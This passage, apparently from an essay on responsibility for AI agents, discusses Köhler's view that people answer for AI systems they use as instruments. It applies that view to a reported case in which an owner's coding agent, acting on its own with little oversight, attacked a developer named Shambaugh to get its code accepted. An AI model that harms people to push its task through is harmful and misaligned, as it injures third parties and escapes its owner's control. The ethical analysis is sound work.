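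Köhler suggests that people can be responsible for what an AI system does because they use it as an instrument, even if the system is an agent. This fits Shambaugh's case quite well. The owner used the agent to contribute code, and it attacked Shambaugh to get that code accepted. The agent acted on its own, which may show that the owner didn't intend the attack. But he also said that he had given it little oversight, which sounds more like an admission of fault than an excuse.
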